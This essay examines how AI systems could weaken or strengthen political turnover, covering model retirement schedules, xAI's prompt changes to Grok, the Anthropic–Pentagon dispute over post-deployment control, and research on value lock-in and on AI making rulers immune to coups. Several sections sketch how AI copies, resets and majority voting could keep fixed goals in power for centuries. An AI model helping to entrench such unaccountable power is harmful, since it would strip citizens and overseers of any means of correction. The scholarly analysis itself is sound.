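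## Updated at once or never replaced: AI systems and long-lived rulers

Premise 3 of the turnover argument is that nobody can hasten or stop replacement at will. Governments have pushed officials out early, but people can sue, resign in public or refuse to go, and they eventually die. AI systems have no generations, and whoever controls one can replace it overnight or could in principle keep it running for centuries.

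### Replacing every adviser on the same day

AI companies replace their models much faster than any government replaces its officials. The table shows how long five well-known models were available.

| Model | Release | Withdrawal | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
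| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview, for developers | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |

A ministry that relied on one of these models would have had a few months' notice to test a successor before it took over every task at once. A career civil service might take about 17 years to replace half its members.

Customers sometimes delay a model's replacement by complaining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users because so many people objected. It withdrew the model again six months later.

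Replacing a model changes little if the new one handles most routine work much as the old one did, which it may. But a supplier can also change an existing model's behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation and that users normally don't see.

The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI used between May and July 2025. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under a July prompt that called for "politically incorrect" answers, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. WUSF (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to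 name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his main concerns.

Musk could change the system's answers quickly but not precisely. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). The instruction to give politically incorrect answers also led to posts praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew it for a time.

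Employees could make such changes too. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that xAI blamed one employee for an unapproved instruction that blocked results accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May 2025 another employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the claim publicly until xAI removed the passage.

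People noticed these changes because millions use Grok and because xAI began publishing its prompts after the May incident. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained about a rightward shift and that an outside programmer had traced it to new instructions. A ministry's internal assistant would have far fewer users, and perhaps nobody outside the ministry could see its prompt.

Changing all the staff together also removes the protection of having many separate people. Suppose 200 caseworkers receive an unlawful instruction, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses or reports it is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99 percent. If 200 copies of one AI system handled the cases and all responded alike, the chance would be 5 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because caseworkers influence each other and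 copies working on different cases won't respond identically.

But a government could also use simultaneous updates to correct an injustice in every office within a day, and the next government could undo a harmful update just as fast. Rewriting a prompt is quicker than replacing a judge, who may serve for decades after the president who appointed her has left office. Without the delay that human staff provide, official practice could shift in favor of AI owners after one election and back after the next.

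### Who controls the update

An agency that uses a supplier's finished chatbot gets whatever instructions the supplier has written. If it buys direct access to the model, it can usually write its own instructions and stay on one version until the supplier retires that version. This choice can make a large difference to the answers. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses ran without the public prompt and gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions than the public version did.

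Governments often want a copy of an AI model on their own closed network for secret work. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to supply models this way to the Pentagon, under a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

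The US government and Anthropic disagreed about who could change Claude after deployment. Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026) reports that the government told a court Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour before or during a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that after deployment it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test each model first. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a deal with the military after Anthropic's contract collapsed.

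In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, even without any bad motive. A month earlier, a California court had set aside a similar designation under a narrower law. Anthropic said it was considering further review of the appeals court's ruling. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

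If Anthropic's technical account is right, a model on a closed network is like an official held over from an earlier government. It keeps the restrictions from its training, and neither the supplier nor a general can fully override them. The Pentagon's remedy was to replace the model throughout the department within six months. Replacing its civilian lawyers that quickly would have been much harder. The ruling may also give the government more leverage over other suppliers, since, on National Law Review's reading, a company could be a supply chain risk merely because it can push software updates.

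Standard contract terms could settle some of these questions in advance. The General Services Administration, which buys for many US agencies, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for contracts that supply AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) says the March draft set requirements for managing changes to a system and overrode the seller's commercial terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says that by June the agency had pulled back from a broad licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose, and that the new version focused on protecting government data. Holland & Knight (2026) expects the final rule to apply across the agency's governmentwide contracts.

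A government could instead download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run. The developer could not then retire or alter the government's copy, so citizens would be safer from the developer. But they would be more exposed to whoever held office, because the government could retrain the model however it liked.

### Keeping one set of goals in power

Copying makes AI staff easy to replace, but it could also let someone keep the same staff indefinitely. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, though they don't claim that anyone will build one. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

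Today, an institution's founders can leave written instructions, but their successors have to interpret them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, founders could spend years explaining their views on difficult cases to an AI system, and the institution could consult that system after they died. The institution's goals could range from keeping decisions democratic to always doing what one small group would have wanted.

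Keeping the stored system intact is the easy part. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. These figures hold only if errors occur independently, so the institution would keep copies in enough places that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

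The AI systems must then pursue the stored goals, a problem researchers call alignment. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, but think an entrenched institution would face an easier version of it. The institution would need only human-level systems, and it could run slow and expensive safety checks because it could forbid rivals from building anything faster.

Goals might still drift as the systems learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset the systems to a state it had tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order and follow the majority. Copies that had learned little could supervise copies that had learned a lot. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could shield them from it, even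 if that meant halting philosophy or new technology.

An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could use loyal AI systems for policing, administration and energy supply, so its opponents couldn't bring it down by refusing to work. It could also use AI to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall.

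They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. Even if they were wrong about millions of years, an institution that kept its goals for just 60 years would outlast most of today's voters, which would still weaken the turnover argument. The main obstacle is that several of the steps need technology that does not yet exist.

| Step | What it needs | Does it exist in 2026? |
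|---|---|---|
| Keep exact copies of an AI system in many places | Ordinary data storage | Yes |
| Reset a system or compare several copies | Ordinary computing | Yes, but nobody has tested it as a way to preserve goals for decades |
| Make a system reliably pursue complex goals | A solution to alignment | No |
| Detect a hidden change in its goals | Tools that can read its internal workings | Only in part |
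| Run a state without human cooperation | AI and robots that can do all essential work | No |
| Keep a ruler alive indefinitely or copy his mind | An end to ageing, or brain emulation | No |

Grok illustrates the gap between the two ends of the table. Copying it is trivial, but in 2025 its owner couldn't make it share his politics consistently across topics.

### Death as a brake

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls death "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no succession and no rival faction, and it might last indefinitely unless outsiders overthrew it.

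MacAskill also thinks values could persist without anyone living forever. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems, whose designers could choose their preferences, and people might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A society's outlook could then stay the same as its members changed. Mannheim thought each generation changed a culture by approaching it afresh, but designed successors would already be committed to it. A dictator might not need much surveillance, since the population would sincerely support him.

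A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period kept being twice as long as the last, the government would have ruled for more than 10,000 years after ten periods.

Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes. If the government had a 10 percent chance of losing power at every stage, it would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of surviving all ten, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, the chance of never losing power would be about 81 percent. Both calculations use generous assumptions, because each stage is twice as long as the one before, so even a constant risk per stage means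 that the risk per year is falling.

AI owners could try something similar on a smaller scale, without controlling a government. Some American states, such as South Dakota, allow family trusts that never expire. The founder of an AI company could put his voting shares in such a trust and ask the trustees to follow an AI system trained on his views. This would be much weaker lock-in, because the trustees could ignore the system and courts or legislators could intervene. But it wouldn't require ending ageing or building an army of robots, and a crude version is probably possible already.

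### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, but the values of these groups often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically, but programmers keep changing it, and it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change.

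He also thinks immortality is not enough to win control, because many immortal beings could keep competing with one another. Biologists long thought of bacteria as immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He therefore thinks the argument needs a single power that somehow keeps its values stable and also takes over the world. The only route in MacAskill's book that he finds remotely plausible is an AI system that improves so suddenly that nobody can catch up, and he doubts this will happen.

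Finnveden and colleagues partly answer the first point by arguing that firms and nations change in part because new people keep joining them, while an institution run by AI could go on consulting its original system. Software rot is harder to dismiss, because a system frozen in 2040 would know nothing about the laws, weapons and companies of 2070. It would either have to learn about them, which could change its goals, or make worse and worse decisions.

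An institution with no rivals might accept bad decisions in exchange for stability. One with competitors probably couldn't, and AI companies today don't. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (trained parameters) of its public models for as long as the company exists, so it could keep Claude 3 Opus in service for decades. But it retired the model after 22 months because it had better ones to sell. The danger of AI systems that are never replaced therefore depends much more on whether competition ends than on whether the systems can be copied.

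Competition could end even if no single AI system suddenly leaps ahead. MacAskill suggests that defending territory might become so much easier than attacking it that several powers could each keep their own order indefinitely. Countries could also end competition by signing treaties that AI systems enforce. Hanson worries that a central body strong enough to limit competition between values, even for the sake of careful moral reflection, could itself freeze those values in place.

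### Would rulers who never aged stay in power?

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he hadn't aged. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how much ageing contributes to the end of authoritarian rule. He found that dictators, who rule for about 12 years on average, would stay in power only four years longer if they didn't age.

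Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk that a ruler will lose power at a given time if he has kept it until then. In its simplest form, with age as the only other factor, the model is

risk after *t* years in office = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*β* × age)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline that depends on time in office, and *β* measures how much the risk rises with age. The risk is high at first, because a new dictator has many enemies, then falls as he gets rid of them. Later it slowly rises again, partly because he ages. Removing the effect of age gives an estimate for a ruler who never grows old.

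Sandberg's explanation is that old age ends relatively few dictatorships. Most dictators fall to the powerful people around them, who "eventually might get fed up" with waiting. The political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) supports this. Of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent, and popular uprisings removed 32.

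Sandberg's analysis is a rough estimate. He called it a "little statistical model", and five years later Finnveden and colleagues still described its publication as forthcoming. Average tenure is also a poor guide to how long the most successful tyrants last. If rulers had an average tenure of 16 years and a constant risk of losing power, 1.7 percent would still last at least 65 years, the time between Stalin's death and the interview. Caplan's figure of 80 percent implies that Stalin's yearly risk would have been about 0.3 percent, compared with about 6 percent for Sandberg's average ruler. Stalin had killed most of his plausible rivals by the late 1930s and then ruled until he died in 1953, so his risk was probably well below average, but it is much harder to say whether it was 18 times lower.

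Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. He finds two explanations for the rise better supported than a third. Medicine keeps dictators alive longer, and they have become better at avoiding removal. There is less support for the idea that they come to power later in life. He attributes the steady age of democratic leaders to regular turnover, and associates older dictators with lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

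### What a dictator's death changes

A dictator's death in office rarely ends the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Insiders usually have strong reasons to agree on a successor quickly, since they could all lose their positions if they fought over the succession.

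But a regime that survives its leader's death can still change its policies. Less than three years after Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a party congress, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao's death. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in both countries. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died of natural causes or in accidents. Growth changed after these deaths, most clearly in autocracies. Because the timing of such deaths is close to random, the leaders were probably part of the reason.

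In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), Daniel Treisman found that richer autocracies are more likely to become democratic, but mostly after the incumbent leader falls from power. In the short run, faster growth helps the leader stay in power. If AI made an autocracy much richer while keeping its ruler in place, its citizens might wait a very long time for that wealth to lead to democracy.

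Longer lives could also restrain some rulers. In autocracies where leaders retire, other insiders can rally around a living predecessor, which often limits how much power the incumbent can gather. The incumbent tends to grow stronger when the predecessor dies. If neither aged, the predecessor could remain a rival for as long as the incumbent ruled.

### If AI also prevented coups

Sandberg's estimate covers dictators who depend on other people. If AI systems took over the work of generals, guards and secret police, those people could no longer turn on the ruler or stand aside while others did. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that aligned AI would eliminate this kind of rebellion, and that a state with a large enough lead in power could suppress any other kind.

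If rulers stay in power for 12 years on average, the risk that a ruler's time in power ends in a given year is 1/12, or about 8.3 percent. If ending ageing raises the average to 16 years, the remaining risk is 1/16, or about 6.3 percent, so ageing accounts for only a quarter of the total. The next table keeps the risk from ageing fixed and reduces the other risks.

| Share of other exits that AI prevents | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing | Years gained by ending ageing |
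|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 16 years | 4 |
| Half | 19 years | 32 years | 13 |
| Two-thirds | 24 years | 48 years | 24 |
| Nine-tenths | 37 years | 160 years | 123 |

Ending ageing adds little to a ruler's time in power while coups remain common, because most rulers would lose power for another reason first. It adds more than a century if AI prevents nine-tenths of those other exits. The calculation treats each risk as constant, although the risk of dying rises steeply in old age. Few rulers who avoided coups would therefore last as long as the lower rows of the second column suggest, so the gain from ending ageing would be even larger. Sandberg's figure of four years applies only if dictators still risk being overthrown by the people around them.

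AI could also expose a dictator to new threats. A malicious update could make a thousand AI guards change sides in the same minute, which would be hard to achieve with human guards. The engineers who maintained the AI guards might replace his generals as the people to fear, and a foreign supplier would be more dangerous still. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. A ruler could protect himself by refusing all updates, but his guards would then gradually fall behind those of his enemies.

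Ageing matters most in offices that nobody can seize by force. Vacancies on the US Supreme Court nearly always come from death, illness or retirement. If medicine ended ageing, perhaps with the help of AI, justices could stay for as long as they liked, and the average wait for a new majority could stretch from decades to centuries. Sandberg had a similar worry that professors might become ever more skilled at academic intrigue. He proposed term limits, perhaps a century in any one job.

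Term limits already keep many elected leaders from staying long enough for ageing to matter, but they work only while someone can enforce them, as El Salvador's experience shows. Term limits for judges would be easier to pass while sitting judges still expect to retire. Judges who expected to live for centuries would have much more to lose, and they might be the ones deciding whether the limits were constitutional.
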